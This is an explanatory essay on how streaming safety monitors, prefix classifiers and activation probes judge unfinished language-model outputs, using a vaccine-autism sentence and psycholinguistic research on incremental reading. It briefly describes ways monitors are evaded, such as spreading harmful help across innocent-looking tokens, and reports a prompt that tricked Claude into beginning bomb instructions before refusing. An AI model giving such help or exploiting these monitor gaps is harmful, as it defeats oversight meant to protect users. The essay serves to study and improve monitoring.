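# When a partial model output commits to a harmful or false claim

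## Partial outputs and the monitors that read them

A language model writes its output one small piece at a time, and many products show each piece to the user immediately. The companies that run these products also run monitors, which read an output, a reasoning trace or a model's internal states and can raise an alarm or stop the text. A monitor that works while the model is still writing has to judge an unfinished text. For example, the sentence "Vaccines cause autism, according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted" becomes an unqualified false medical claim if it is cut off after "autism". The full sentence attributes that claim to a retracted paper. What should a monitor do when it has seen only the first three words?

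Stopping the text seems right if a full stop comes next and wrong if the comma does. The monitor has only those three words, so its result is the same in both cases, and analyzing them better will not make it right both times. It can let the text through, stop it, or hold it briefly until more text arrives. The choice depends on what it means for an unfinished output to commit to a claim. Commitment could be defined by the output's wording, its probable continuation, what is already determined inside the model, or what the reader has already seen.

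### How the text arrives

The pieces are tokens, which a language model writes one at a time. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per English token. By that estimate, the twelve-word vaccine sentence is about sixteen tokens long, and the cut falls after about four. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the user's prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the finished output, the model draws each token y_t from the distribution p(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

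A prefix is the part of an output that the model has written so far, and a continuation is any text that could follow it. Some continuations of "Vaccines cause autism" keep the claim, while others negate it, such as "in no study that has held up". The monitor reads the prefix before the model has written any continuation.

Whoever builds the product decides whether the user also sees the prefix. By default, OpenAI's interface for developers sends nothing until the whole output is ready. Developers can instead use streaming, which shows the output to the user as the model writes it. The sample output in OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* is a joke that arrives in twelve pieces ("Why", "don't", "scientists" and so on), and the pun doesn't appear until the second-to-last piece.

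Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its final answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delivers this text in separate blocks before the response and does not always return it to the user. OpenAI bills for it as output but does not show it as part of the answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that the trace is ordinary text, which special markers separate from the answer so that a parser can send it to its own stream. Some models also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

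A reasoning trace has prefixes just as an answer does, but they need to be read differently because a sentence in a trace may be a guess that the model is about to reject. For example, "perhaps vaccines cause autism" can be the first step of a refutation. If the trace is hidden, the monitor can also read several paragraphs before deciding anything, without the user seeing any harmful text in the meantime.

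### What a monitor can read

Conventional monitors judge a model's output only after it is complete. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call this full detection and contrast it with partial detection, in which the monitor can step in midway. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, uses full detection. So do the moderation scores that developers can request from OpenAI along with an output, which arrive only after the full output is available. A full-detection monitor can use the whole text in its judgment, so if an output mentions "autism" and later says "retracted", the monitor reads both words before deciding.

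Other monitors read each prefix as the output grows. Some developers built these by repeatedly running a full-text classifier on the unfinished text. Li and colleagues object that such a classifier learned from complete responses and treats every prefix as a complete response. The classifier is also more accurate when it has more text, so it tends to stop harmful outputs late. Newer designs train on prefixes from the start.

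Monitors differ in how often they check an output. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each monitor by its schedule of checks. For an output of T tokens, a full-text monitor has the schedule (T), a single check at the end, and a token-level monitor has the schedule (1, 2, …, T). The SentGuard monitor checks at the end of each sentence.

Most prefix monitors check whether the text has already become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how harmful the likely continuations are, and gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words contain no instructions, though instructions will probably follow, so a monitor that looks for explicit harm may pass them, whereas a forecast of the continuation would score them high. The vaccine case is the reverse, because the harmful-looking content is already in the text and may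 be retracted later.

The remaining kind of monitor uses more than the text. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. This probe multiplies each token's activations at one layer in the middle of the model by a learned set of weights to get a score per token, averages the scores, and fires if the average passes a threshold.

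Probes add little expense because the model has already computed its activations, so the only extra work is running the probe. A second language model of similar ability, reading everything the first one handles, could double the bill. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, its main family of models. But the experiments behind that decision concerned users' prompts, which are complete when the probe reads them, and Kramár and colleagues leave outputs to future work. Other researchers have built monitors that read activations while the model is writing. *Kelp* (2025) presents one that runs alongside the model, and *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes another that checks each token before the user sees it.

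Activations might also carry information that the prefix lacks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes a rhyming couplet. The concept "rabbit", the rhyme that would end the second line, was active before the model began that line, although the researchers had expected to find no planning. The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed the concept, and in "green", which didn't rhyme, when they injected that concept instead.

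If something similar holds for factual claims, a probe reading the model at "autism" could in principle detect that an attribution is coming, and so distinguish two cases that look identical in the text. This is far from certain, because a rhyme at the end of a short line is much easier to plan than the qualification of a medical claim, and Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. As Kavumba and colleagues note, probes also need access to the model's internals and are tied to a particular architecture and version, whereas a monitor that reads text can in principle work with any model.

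### Too late or too early

When a monitor judges the finished text, the operator can either hold the response back until the check finishes or show it immediately and risk the user reading something harmful before then. Kavumba and colleagues call this choice undesirable.

Withholding an answer until it is complete makes users wait longer to see any of it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, over 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the mean wait for the first token was about 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.7 seconds without it. The sample is tiny and the exact figures matter little, but the wait without streaming grows with the length of the answer, and answers have become long.

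Showing the text first has a different drawback, because harmful content can reach the user before it is scanned. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a setting that lets customers choose between the two approaches. In the default synchronous mode, the service holds back one or more chunks of the response until it has scanned them. In asynchronous mode, it sends every chunk immediately and scans in the background. If it finds inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user has already received the one that triggered the block. Synchronous mode avoids this, but it has to judge the response chunk by chunk, before the rest of it exists.

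A monitor that checks partial output can raise a false alarm, firing on an output that would be harmless or true when finished. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text on preventing overdoses that a monitor blocks at the word "overdose" in the phrase "how to overdose". The vaccine sentence would also cause a false alarm if the monitor stopped it at "autism" and the model had been about to write the rest. The paper also describes the opposite failure, where the monitor misses harmful output. A user can trick a model into spreading harmful help over words that look innocent one at a time, and a monitor that evaluates each token as it comes may never fire.

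Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely because each check is another chance for the monitor to fire wrongly. Yu and colleagues count a safe response as wrongly flagged if the monitor fires on any of its prefixes, which is fair because a single firing is enough to stop the text. Suppose each check has a one in a thousand chance of firing wrongly, independently of the others. A monitor that checks a harmless 500-token answer once, at the end, will wrongly flag it one time in a thousand, while one that checks after every token will stop it with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their words, so in practice the errors cluster and the true figure would be lower, though still well above one in a thousand.

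The usual remedy for false alarms is to require more evidence before the monitor acts. Li and colleagues' monitor stops the text only after classifying k tokens as harmful, where k is a number the operator sets. In most of their tests, Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Both rules reduce false alarms but let more harmful text through before the monitor acts, and if k is too high, the monitor misses some harmful outputs altogether.

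SentGuard uses a buffer. The model writes the next sentence out of sight while the monitor checks the text up to the end of the last one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This solves the vaccine example, because the attribution comes before the full stop. It doesn't solve a small variation: "Vaccines cause autism. That, at least, was the claim of a 1998 paper, since retracted." The first sentence is complete and false, and the correction comes in the second. A longer buffer would let the monitor see both sentences, but the user would wait longer, and a correction can also come a paragraph later.

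An output can also change direction without changing the meaning of what came before. Anthropic's researchers studied a prompt that tricked Claude into spelling out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words. The model began to give instructions for making one and refused to continue only after finishing the sentence. A monitor that read the text mid-sentence would have caught the model giving harmful help just before it refused. An alarm at that point would not clearly have been false. Unlike the word "retracted" in the vaccine sentence, the refusal didn't change the meaning of the words before it, and anything useful in them stayed useful.

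### What human readers have to do with it

Psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret unfinished sentences. People build a sentence's meaning word by word, before it ends, which is called incremental interpretation. For example, someone who has read "The critic wrote the book" already thinks of the critic as the book's author, but the sentence may continue "was enlightening", in which case the critic was only praising the book.

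A garden-path sentence is one whose opening invites a reading that later words rule out. The best-known example, from the psychologist Thomas Bever, is "The horse raced past the barn fell." Nearly everyone takes "raced" as the main verb and has to reread the sentence on reaching "fell". In the correct reading, someone raced the horse past the barn, and the horse fell.

This research bears on monitors mainly because people read the output as it streams. If readers took in nothing until a sentence ended, showing them "Vaccines cause autism" for half a second would be harmless, and the monitor could wait for the rest. But if they form the belief at "autism", it matters a good deal whether reading "retracted" later in the sentence removes it, and experiments on readers can address that. Such experiments can also show what readers take a prefix to mean, as opposed to what it could turn out to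 mean.

The comparison is loose, however, because the late word in Bever's sentence changes the grammar of the early ones, whereas "cause" stays a main verb throughout the vaccine sentence and only the source vouching for the claim changes. Streamed text also tends to appear faster than users read it. If the retraction appears within a second of "autism", many users will never have read the prefix on its own.

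A monitor also does not have to read the way people do. It can reprocess the whole prefix after every token, assign probabilities to several continuations without settling on one, and, unlike a reader, delay the text. It can also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, it might flag the word "overdose" in a leaflet on preventing overdoses, though few readers would be alarmed by it there. Many monitors are themselves language models trained on human writing, so they may have picked up some human reading habits, but experiments are needed to determine how many.

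## Four senses in which a partial output can be committed

Designers of spoken dialogue systems call a unit of output "committed" when the component that produced it guarantees never to revoke it. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes a speech recognizer that passes on the word "four" before the speaker has finished saying "forty". The recognizer then has to revoke "four", and other parts of the system have to discard anything they built on it. Each unit that the recognizer passes on therefore carries a field that records whether it is committed.

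Streamed text from a language model carries no such field, so a monitor has to infer whether the output is committed, which can mean four things. Textual commitment means that the prefix already states the claim, so only an explicit retraction could take it back. Predictive commitment means that nearly all likely continuations lead to a finished text that makes the claim or does the harm. Internal commitment means that the model's own preference for one outcome no longer changes from that point on. Disclosure means that the content has reached the reader and nobody can withdraw it.

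### Why "every continuation" is too strict a test

Under a more cautious definition, a prefix commits to a claim only if every possible continuation keeps it. Runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, uses a test of this kind. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), using definitions from Kupferman and Vardi, calls a prefix good for a property if every continuation satisfies the property, and bad if none does. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a prefix inconclusive if it is neither, and proves that a monitor's verdict of good or bad is permanent.

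Suppose the property is "the finished output claims that vaccines cause autism". The prefix "Vaccines cause autism" is not good, because "but that is false" can follow. Ten pages of argument for the claim are not good either, because the next page can begin "None of this is true". No prefix is bad, because the claim can follow even a sound account of vaccine safety. A strict monitor therefore could not give a verdict until the model wrote the end-of-output token, so it would be no better than a monitor that reads only finished text.

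A text that says "Vaccines cause autism, but that is false" hardly commits to the claim, even if it contradicts itself rather than denying the claim. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences of the form "p, but it isn't" as its standard contradictions, and in its tests of language models these generally ranked as the least sensible of three kinds of sentence. The claim can also always be reversed more smoothly, for example with "or so people believed in 2000".

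Knowing which system is writing doesn't make the strict test much easier to meet. Bollig points out that the classical theory assumes a system that could produce any sequence, and that a monitor with a model of the system can rule some sequences out. But a language model gives every token some probability at every step. Some products discard the least likely tokens, though these rarely include "but". The test can be met only in special cases, such as when a developer restricts the answer to the single word "true" or "false", or when the output is about to hit its length limit.

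A usable test has to relax the requirement that a commitment hold in every continuation. Textual commitment does this by ignoring explicit retractions, and predictive commitment does it by weighting continuations by their probability.

### Asserting, quoting and retracting

Text can contain the words of a claim without making it. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished utterances that assert their content from utterances that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", which contains the words "it is raining" but does not assert that it is. Quoting or reporting a claim does not assert it either. Neither "If vaccines cause autism, unvaccinated children should have lower rates" nor "The leaflet said that vaccines cause autism" asserts that vaccines cause autism, and in both sentences the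 words that signal this come before the claim. In "Vaccines cause autism, according to a 1998 paper that was later retracted", they come after it, so the monitor can receive the claim without them.

Commitment accounts of assertion hold that a speaker takes on responsibility by asserting something. For C. S. Peirce, the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim is false. Robert Brandom holds that the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and gives listeners a licence to repeat it. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares the two and finds Brandom's kind more defensible. John MacFarlane, restating Brandom's idea, adds that a speaker can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the assertion.

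A prefix is textually committed to a claim if it asserts the claim in the output's own voice, so that the claim stands in every continuation that doesn't explicitly retract it.

By this definition, "Vaccines cause autism" with no full stop is not yet committed. Adding "according to a 1998 paper" turns the sentence into a report before it has become an assertion, so nothing is retracted. Caponetto argues in *Actually, Scratch That!* that a speaker can only retract an act that was actually performed, and before the sentence ends there is no such act. If the model instead puts a full stop after "autism" and then writes "That, at least, was the claim of a 1998 paper, since retracted", it has to undo an assertion that the reader was entitled to rely on.

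A full stop is only a rough guide to whether an output has committed to a claim, because a whole paragraph of complete sentences after "Opponents of vaccination believe the following" can report other people's beliefs without endorsing them. A hedge such as "perhaps" or "I think" weakens the commitment without removing it, so a monitor also needs a rule for hedged claims.

Whether a chatbot can assert anything is also disputed. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, presents a dilemma: either these machines do not really speak, or the notion of responsibility has to be broadened to cover them. The textual test can leave this open, because it depends on what a reader may fairly take the text to assert, regardless of who is responsible for it.

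Many classifiers handle the distinction between use and mention badly. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes a typical error, in which a classifier flags a comment as toxic although its writer was only reporting that someone else's insult had been deleted. The safety classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) defines misinformation to include false claims "presented as fact", which makes assertion part of the definition. Yet it still wrongly flags some harmless prompts that only mention a sensitive subject.

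General language models seem to do better when a task depends on the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models the sentence "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This is absurd as a sincere statement, but it makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and then commenting on it. Changing the setting from assertion to reading aloud raised the share of "makes sense" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the same change added 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. However, the reasoning traces suggest that the models were recalling a famous puzzle, Moore's paradox, rather than thinking about what the speaker believed, so the skill may not carry over to half a sentence about vaccines.

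### How probable is "nearly all"?

Let C be the event that the finished text makes the claim or does the harm. With x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_t for the tokens so far, the prefix is predictively committed if

P(C | x, y₁, …, y_t) ≥ 1 − ε.

ε is the share of continuations, weighted by probability, that is allowed to turn out otherwise. Setting ε to zero is in practice the same as using the strict test. At 0.5, anything more likely than not would count as committed, even though it might easily go the other way.

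A small ε also makes the commitment more likely to last. Predictive commitment can lapse, unlike Bollig's verdicts, because an unlikely word may come next. But the current probability of C is always the average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by how likely each token is. It follows from Ville's inequality that if C has probability 1 − ε after a given prefix, the chance of that probability ever falling to one half is at most 2ε. That is 2 per cent for ε = 0.01, but for ε = 0.2 it could be as high as 40 per cent, which is too high to call the prefix "committed".

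However, a very small ε delays the verdict that a text is committed and makes that verdict hard to check. An evaluator who estimates the probability by sampling must see about 300 continuations, all ending in C, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred would end differently. A value near 0.01 is a reasonable compromise for defining commitment, but it shouldn't determine when to act, since a monitor might rightly stop a text that has a 30 per cent chance of leading to something terrible.

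Existing monitors use looser versions of the same idea. One prompt in *ForeSight* (2026) instructs a language model to predict, from the prefix alone, whether a check of the complete reply would label it harmful. If the prefix is short or ambiguous, the model is told to answer "safe" unless the danger is already clear. This tests for predictive commitment but leaves the choice of ε to the model. Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to estimate the average harm score of likely continuations. If every score is 0 or 1, this average equals P(C). If scores can fall in between, an average of 0.5 could mean that all the continuations are moderately harmful, or that half are harmless and half are as harmful as possible.

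### Inside the model and in front of the reader

Internal commitment concerns what the model would answer if it had to answer immediately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define it for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes/no question, they compute after each token

δ_t = log P("yes" now) − log P("no" now),

where each probability covers several ways of phrasing the answer. A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative one "no". The model is committed from the first token at which δ favours the answer it eventually gives by at least 2, provided that δ never changes sides before the answer appears. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

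Because of the proviso, this can only be judged in hindsight. A monitor reading the output as it is generated can see that the preference is strong, but not whether it will last. The measure also tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In one arithmetic task, eight runs settled early on wrong answers. For open-ended text, the two "answers" would have to be that the finished text makes the claim and that it does not. These are much harder to score because neither has a fixed wording.

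Whether a prefix has been disclosed depends on whether the product has streamed it to the user or is still holding it in a buffer. An interface can delete a sentence from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then. Text in a hidden reasoning trace is not disclosed unless the model repeats it in the answer.

Each sense can hold while the other three fail:

- **Textual commitment alone.** A developer's hidden instructions tell a model to open with a popular myth and then demolish it. The model writes "Vaccines cause autism." into a buffer. The text asserts the claim, but nearly every continuation will retract it, the model's preference is settled against it, and no user has seen it.
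- **Predictive commitment alone.** In a hidden trace, a model is working out whether 17 + 25 + 38 + 41 is even, and has miscopied 38 as 39. If it adds carefully and doesn't check the question again, it will reach 122 and wrongly answer "yes". Nearly all continuations go that way, though the trace states no answer yet and the model, if it had to answer now, might do no better than a coin toss.
- **Internal commitment alone.** A model is considering in a hidden trace whether a poisonous mushroom is edible. From an early token it favours "yes" with a probability of 0.9, and in this run it never changes its preference. That passes the threshold of 0.88. But if one continuation in ten would have ended in "no", predictive commitment with ε = 0.01 fails.
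- **Disclosure alone.** A user has just read "Vaccines cause autism" in a streamed answer, with no full stop yet. The attribution may still come, and the model's preference has not settled.

The mushroom example depends partly on the two thresholds. More fundamentally, internal commitment describes the single run that took place, while predictive commitment covers all the runs that could have followed from the same prefix.

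### False claims and harmful content

Suppose a model writes a private person's home address. No later words can undo the disclosure, so the strict test works here, though it is useless for claims. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the general form of the contrast. If a property requires that a bad state never occur, any prefix containing that state violates it, whatever follows. But no prefix can show a violation of the property that every request eventually gets an answer, because the answer might still come. Writing the address is like reaching the bad state, while a false claim is like an unanswered request, since a correction might still follow.

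On Caponetto's account, retracting an assertion ends the responsibilities it created, from that moment on, but does not undo what it has already caused. After "She lives at 14 Mill Lane. I withdraw that", nobody vouches for the address any longer, but the reader still knows it. A false claim about vaccines does most of its damage because people believe it, so a correction that changes their belief can repair most of the damage. Finding out whether corrections change beliefs requires experiments on readers.

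The monitor therefore limits what the reader learns if it stops an address after the street name, but it leaves the reader without the correction if it stops the vaccine sentence at "autism".

The division is not perfectly clean, because people act on false claims. Imagine a voice assistant in a car that says "The bridge ahead is down, brake now" and corrects itself two seconds later. The correction fixes the driver's belief, but it can't undo a collision that the braking has already caused. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower example, in which a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, when it is really 15, and later discovers the mistake. If the client can still appeal, the correction prevents the harm. If the deadline has passed, the correction prevents nothing, and a theory that judges acts purely by their consequences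 no longer requires it, though a duty not to leave the client believing something false still does.

So a false claim can become as irreversible as a disclosed address, and the time available to correct it ranges from a second or two for the driver to two weeks for the client. For most medical or historical claims in a chat window, a correction in the same sentence arrives long before the reader acts, so a monitor can wait for it unless the text urges immediate action.

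A dangerous procedure that lacks its last step is harder to classify. Suppose a model has streamed nine of the ten steps for making a poison. Predictive commitment almost certainly holds, because nearly every continuation supplies the tenth. Disclosure holds for the first nine steps, but how much harm they do depends on the missing one. If any chemistry student could fill it in, the reader already has the recipe. If it is the difficult part, stopping now prevents most of the harm. Unlike an address, a procedure can be disclosed gradually, with no single token at which it becomes dangerous.

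*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests a criterion under which text is unsafe only if it explicitly gives actionable details of a procedure. By that criterion, the nine steps would probably be unsafe, but the title of the list would not. Models told to apply the criterion sometimes blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure, so a monitor built on such a model might stop the list at its title. That would prevent the harm here, but the same error would also block a history of the poison.

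A correction can itself be harmful. In "She lives at 14 Mill Lane. Sorry, that's wrong, it's number 16", the second sentence corrects a false address by disclosing the real one. A monitor that treated every correction as a sign of safety would miss the disclosure.

### The vaccine sentence, word by word

In the table below, the claim is that vaccines cause autism, and the product streams each word immediately. The probabilities are invented for illustration. The predictive column gives the probability that the finished text makes the claim, which must be at least 0.99 to count as commitment. The internal column gives the model's preference for making the claim if it had to decide at that word. The last row shows the other way the text could have continued after "autism".

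| Latest word | Textual commitment | Predictive (illustrative) | Internal (illustrative) | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | no | 0.05 | 0.10, changes later | no |
| cause | no | 0.15 | 0.25, changes later | no |
| autism | no | 0.40 | 0.60, changes later | yes |
| according | no | 0.15 | 0.10, settled against | yes |
| to | no | 0.15 | 0.10, settled against | yes |
| a | no | 0.15 | 0.10, settled against | yes |
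| 1998 | no | 0.10 | 0.06, settled against | yes |
| paper | no | 0.10 | 0.06, settled against | yes |
| that | no | 0.10 | 0.06, settled against | yes |
| was | no | 0.08 | 0.05, settled against | yes |
| later | no | 0.08 | 0.05, settled against | yes |
| retracted | no | 0.01 | 0.02, settled against | yes |
| *or:* autism + full stop | yes | 0.85 | 0.95, settled for, unless it changes later | yes |

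Of the four senses, only disclosure holds at "autism". The probability of 0.40 there is an average over possible continuations. If a full stop follows a third of the time and raises the probability to 0.85, the other continuations must average about 0.18. Even after the full stop, predictive commitment does not hold, because the model may still retract the claim in the next sentence.

The internal preference is strongly against the claim at the first word, but this doesn't count as commitment because the preference reverses at "autism". It settles at "according". If the model had planned the attribution, as Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme, the preference would have settled sooner.

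The attribution alone does not make the sentence safe, because the word after "later" could be "confirmed", and the finished text would then support the claim. The probability falls to 0.01 only at "retracted", which commits the text, in the predictive sense, to not making the claim. A monitor that held back the whole sentence until then would change the disclosure column to "no" in every row and leave the other three columns unchanged.

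## How people interpret a sentence before it ends

Half a sentence can mislead readers only if they interpret it before the rest arrives. Experiments since the 1970s show that people usually do, often within half a second of a word and sometimes before the word ends. But they can take much longer to settle some parts of the meaning.

### Shadowing and eye movements

In speech shadowing, a person repeats a sentence aloud while still listening to it. *Linguistic Structure and Speech Shadowing at Very Short Latencies* (Marslen-Wilson, 1973) used this task to find out how soon listeners use grammar and meaning. The closest shadowers stayed only about 250 milliseconds behind the speaker, roughly the length of a syllable. A good mimic might do that without understanding anything, so the shadowers' mistakes are better evidence than their speed. When close shadowers said a wrong word, it usually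 fitted the grammar and meaning of the sentence up to that point, which would not have happened if they had just been copying sounds.

Eye movements show the same thing without anyone having to speak. In *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995) tracked people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions to touch or move real objects. When told to "touch the starred yellow square", people looked at the right block about 250 milliseconds after the end of the first word that singled it out. If only one block had stars, they looked at it after hearing "starred", without waiting for "square". An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so they had identified the block almost as soon as the word ended.

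When people were asked to pick up the candy, they began to look at it 145 milliseconds after the end of the word "candy", which means they had recognized the word before it ended. If there was also a candle on the table, they took 230 milliseconds, because the two words start with the same sounds and listeners needed the last part to tell them apart.

Listeners can also anticipate words the speaker hasn't said yet. Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 students pictures such as a boy sitting among a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon. The students heard either "the boy will eat the cake" or "the boy will move the cake" and judged whether the sentence could apply to the picture. Only the cake was edible, but the boy could move any of the objects. When the verb was "eat", the students first looked at the cake on average 85 milliseconds before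 the word "cake" began, compared with 127 milliseconds after it began when the verb was "move".

The judgement task may have encouraged guessing, so Altmann and Kamide repeated the experiment with 24 new students who only had to look and listen. The first look now came an average of 291 milliseconds after the start of "cake" in the "eat" sentences and 536 milliseconds after it in the "move" sentences. Listeners still looked about a quarter of a second sooner after "eat", but their average first look no longer came before the noun began. They looked before the noun on 32 per cent of trials after "eat" and 18 per cent after "move". People therefore do anticipate, but how far they anticipate depends on what they are trying to do.

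Looking at the cake also doesn't show that people have decided the boy will eat it, and Altmann and Kamide accept that the verb may only narrow down the candidates. They describe an earlier reading experiment by Altmann that comes closer to showing a decision. People read that Andrea had written a card for a politician. They then read, one word at a time, that "she sent a little rattle to" someone, and said after each word whether the text still made sense. On 30 per cent of trials they objected at "rattle", compared with 5 per cent when the card was for an infant. A rattle is an odd present only if the reader has already assumed that the politician will receive it, and the text went on to say that it was for the politician's baby. The readers who objected made much the same mistake as a monitor that stops a harmless answer too early.

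According to the review *The Time Course of Interpretation in Speech Comprehension*, what listeners hear immediately influences their interpretation, but later sounds can still change their first hypotheses about earlier ones.

### One reading or several

People also interpret grammar before a sentence ends. In "Put the apple on the towel in the box", the words "on the towel" could say where to put the apple or which apple to pick up. Tanenhaus and colleagues gave this kind of instruction to six people. When the table held one apple (on a towel), an empty towel and a box, the listeners looked at the empty towel on 55 per cent of trials, so they had taken it for the destination. They never looked there when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box". The experimenters then added a second apple, on a napkin. Listeners now needed to know which apple was meant, so they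 took "on the towel" as identifying it and usually looked to the box without first looking at the empty towel.

Six people is a very small sample, and the setting was unusually helpful because every relevant object was in view. Ferreira et al. (2013) report that listeners interpret such sentences differently depending on the visual display and the time available. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no such display, only the conversation so far.

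In the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers think at "the deer" that the man is hunting the deer. At "ran", they find out that the deer is the subject of a new clause and that "hunted" has no stated object. Psychologists disagree about what happens in the mind during the ambiguous stretch before "ran".

On a serial account, the reader considers one interpretation at a time. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner, who did much to develop this view, argued that readers start with the simplest grammatical structure that fits. If a later word rules it out, they have to go back and build another, which psychologists call reanalysis. On a parallel account, the reader keeps several interpretations in mind and gives each a weight, and a later word only shifts weight among them. On intermediate accounts, people hold a few interpretations at once and drop the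 unlikely ones because memory is limited.

The apple experiment tested whether listeners choose a grammatical structure first and consult the situation afterwards, and its results are evidence that they do not. It does not settle whether listeners follow one reading at a time or several, because a listener who follows only one could still use the objects on the table to choose it.

The difference affects what it means for a reader to have committed to an interpretation. At "the deer", a parallel reader strongly favors one reading but keeps another available, like a monitor that assigns probabilities to continuations. A serial reader keeps only one reading and, if it fails, has to build a second from scratch, using words the reader may only half remember.

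### Surprisal and the deer

Parallel accounts make a numerical prediction about how hard each word should be. The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a word with probability 1/8 has three bits, and a word that was certain has zero. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed, the time a reader needs for a word grows in proportion to its surprisal.

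Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", a reader gives the object reading, in which the man hunts the deer, a probability of 0.9 and the other reading 0.1. Suppose also that "ran" has a probability of 0.001 under the object reading, which leaves room for a slip or a very odd construction, and 0.1 under the other. All these numbers are invented. The total probability of "ran" is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

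so its surprisal is −log₂ 0.0109, or about 6.5 bits. The object reading contributed 0.0009 of that total, so its new probability is 0.0009 / 0.0109, or about 8 per cent. A single word has taken it from 90 per cent to 8.

A comma after "hunted" would have removed the ambiguity. "Ran" would then have had a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.3 bits, so the garden path accounts for the other 3.2 bits.

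Surprisal, however, combines two quantities. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) uses a formula that splits it into the size of the shift between readings and the surprisal that the word would still have after that shift. For the deer sentence, the first part is about 2.6 bits and the second is about 3.9. More than half of the surprisal at "ran" therefore comes from the many other things a deer might have done, rather than from a change in how the reader understands the grammar. Similarly, the last word of "The dog chased the table" is much more surprising than the last word of "The dog chased the cat", though the grammar is identical.

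### How well surprisal predicts real garden paths

Researchers can test surprisal theory on real sentences using probabilities from language models. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected reading times from 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word. The researchers first used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each unit of surprisal adds. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each unit added 1.12 milliseconds on the word itself and the same amount on the next word. They then used these estimates to predict how much garden-path sentences would slow readers down, and compared the predictions with the measured slowdowns.

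The predicted slowdowns were far too small. "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", where someone fed the lamb to the girl, is an example of the hardest of three sentence types. It slowed readers by 202 milliseconds on the word after "remained", compared with a version that had "who was" before "fed". The slowdown predicted from GPT-2's surprisal was 7 milliseconds. Sentences built like the one about the deer slowed readers by 150 milliseconds. At GPT-2's rate, the 3.2 extra bits in the invented example would add less than 4 milliseconds. The easiest type, such as "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", slowed readers by 64 milliseconds, ten times the prediction. The models' predictions were also about the same for all three types, although the actual slowdowns differed.

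Pressing a key for every word is not normal reading, and people cannot go back, so the method might explain these results. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the eyes of 368 people who could see the whole sentence, and compared their eye movements with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from many models. When readers moved straight on from the critical word, the ambiguity slowed them by 17 milliseconds, close to the 12 predicted from GPT-2's surprisal. When they looked back, the ambiguity added 313 milliseconds before they got past the word, but the largest prediction was 29. The ambiguity also nearly doubled how often they looked back, while the models predicted a rise of 8 per cent.

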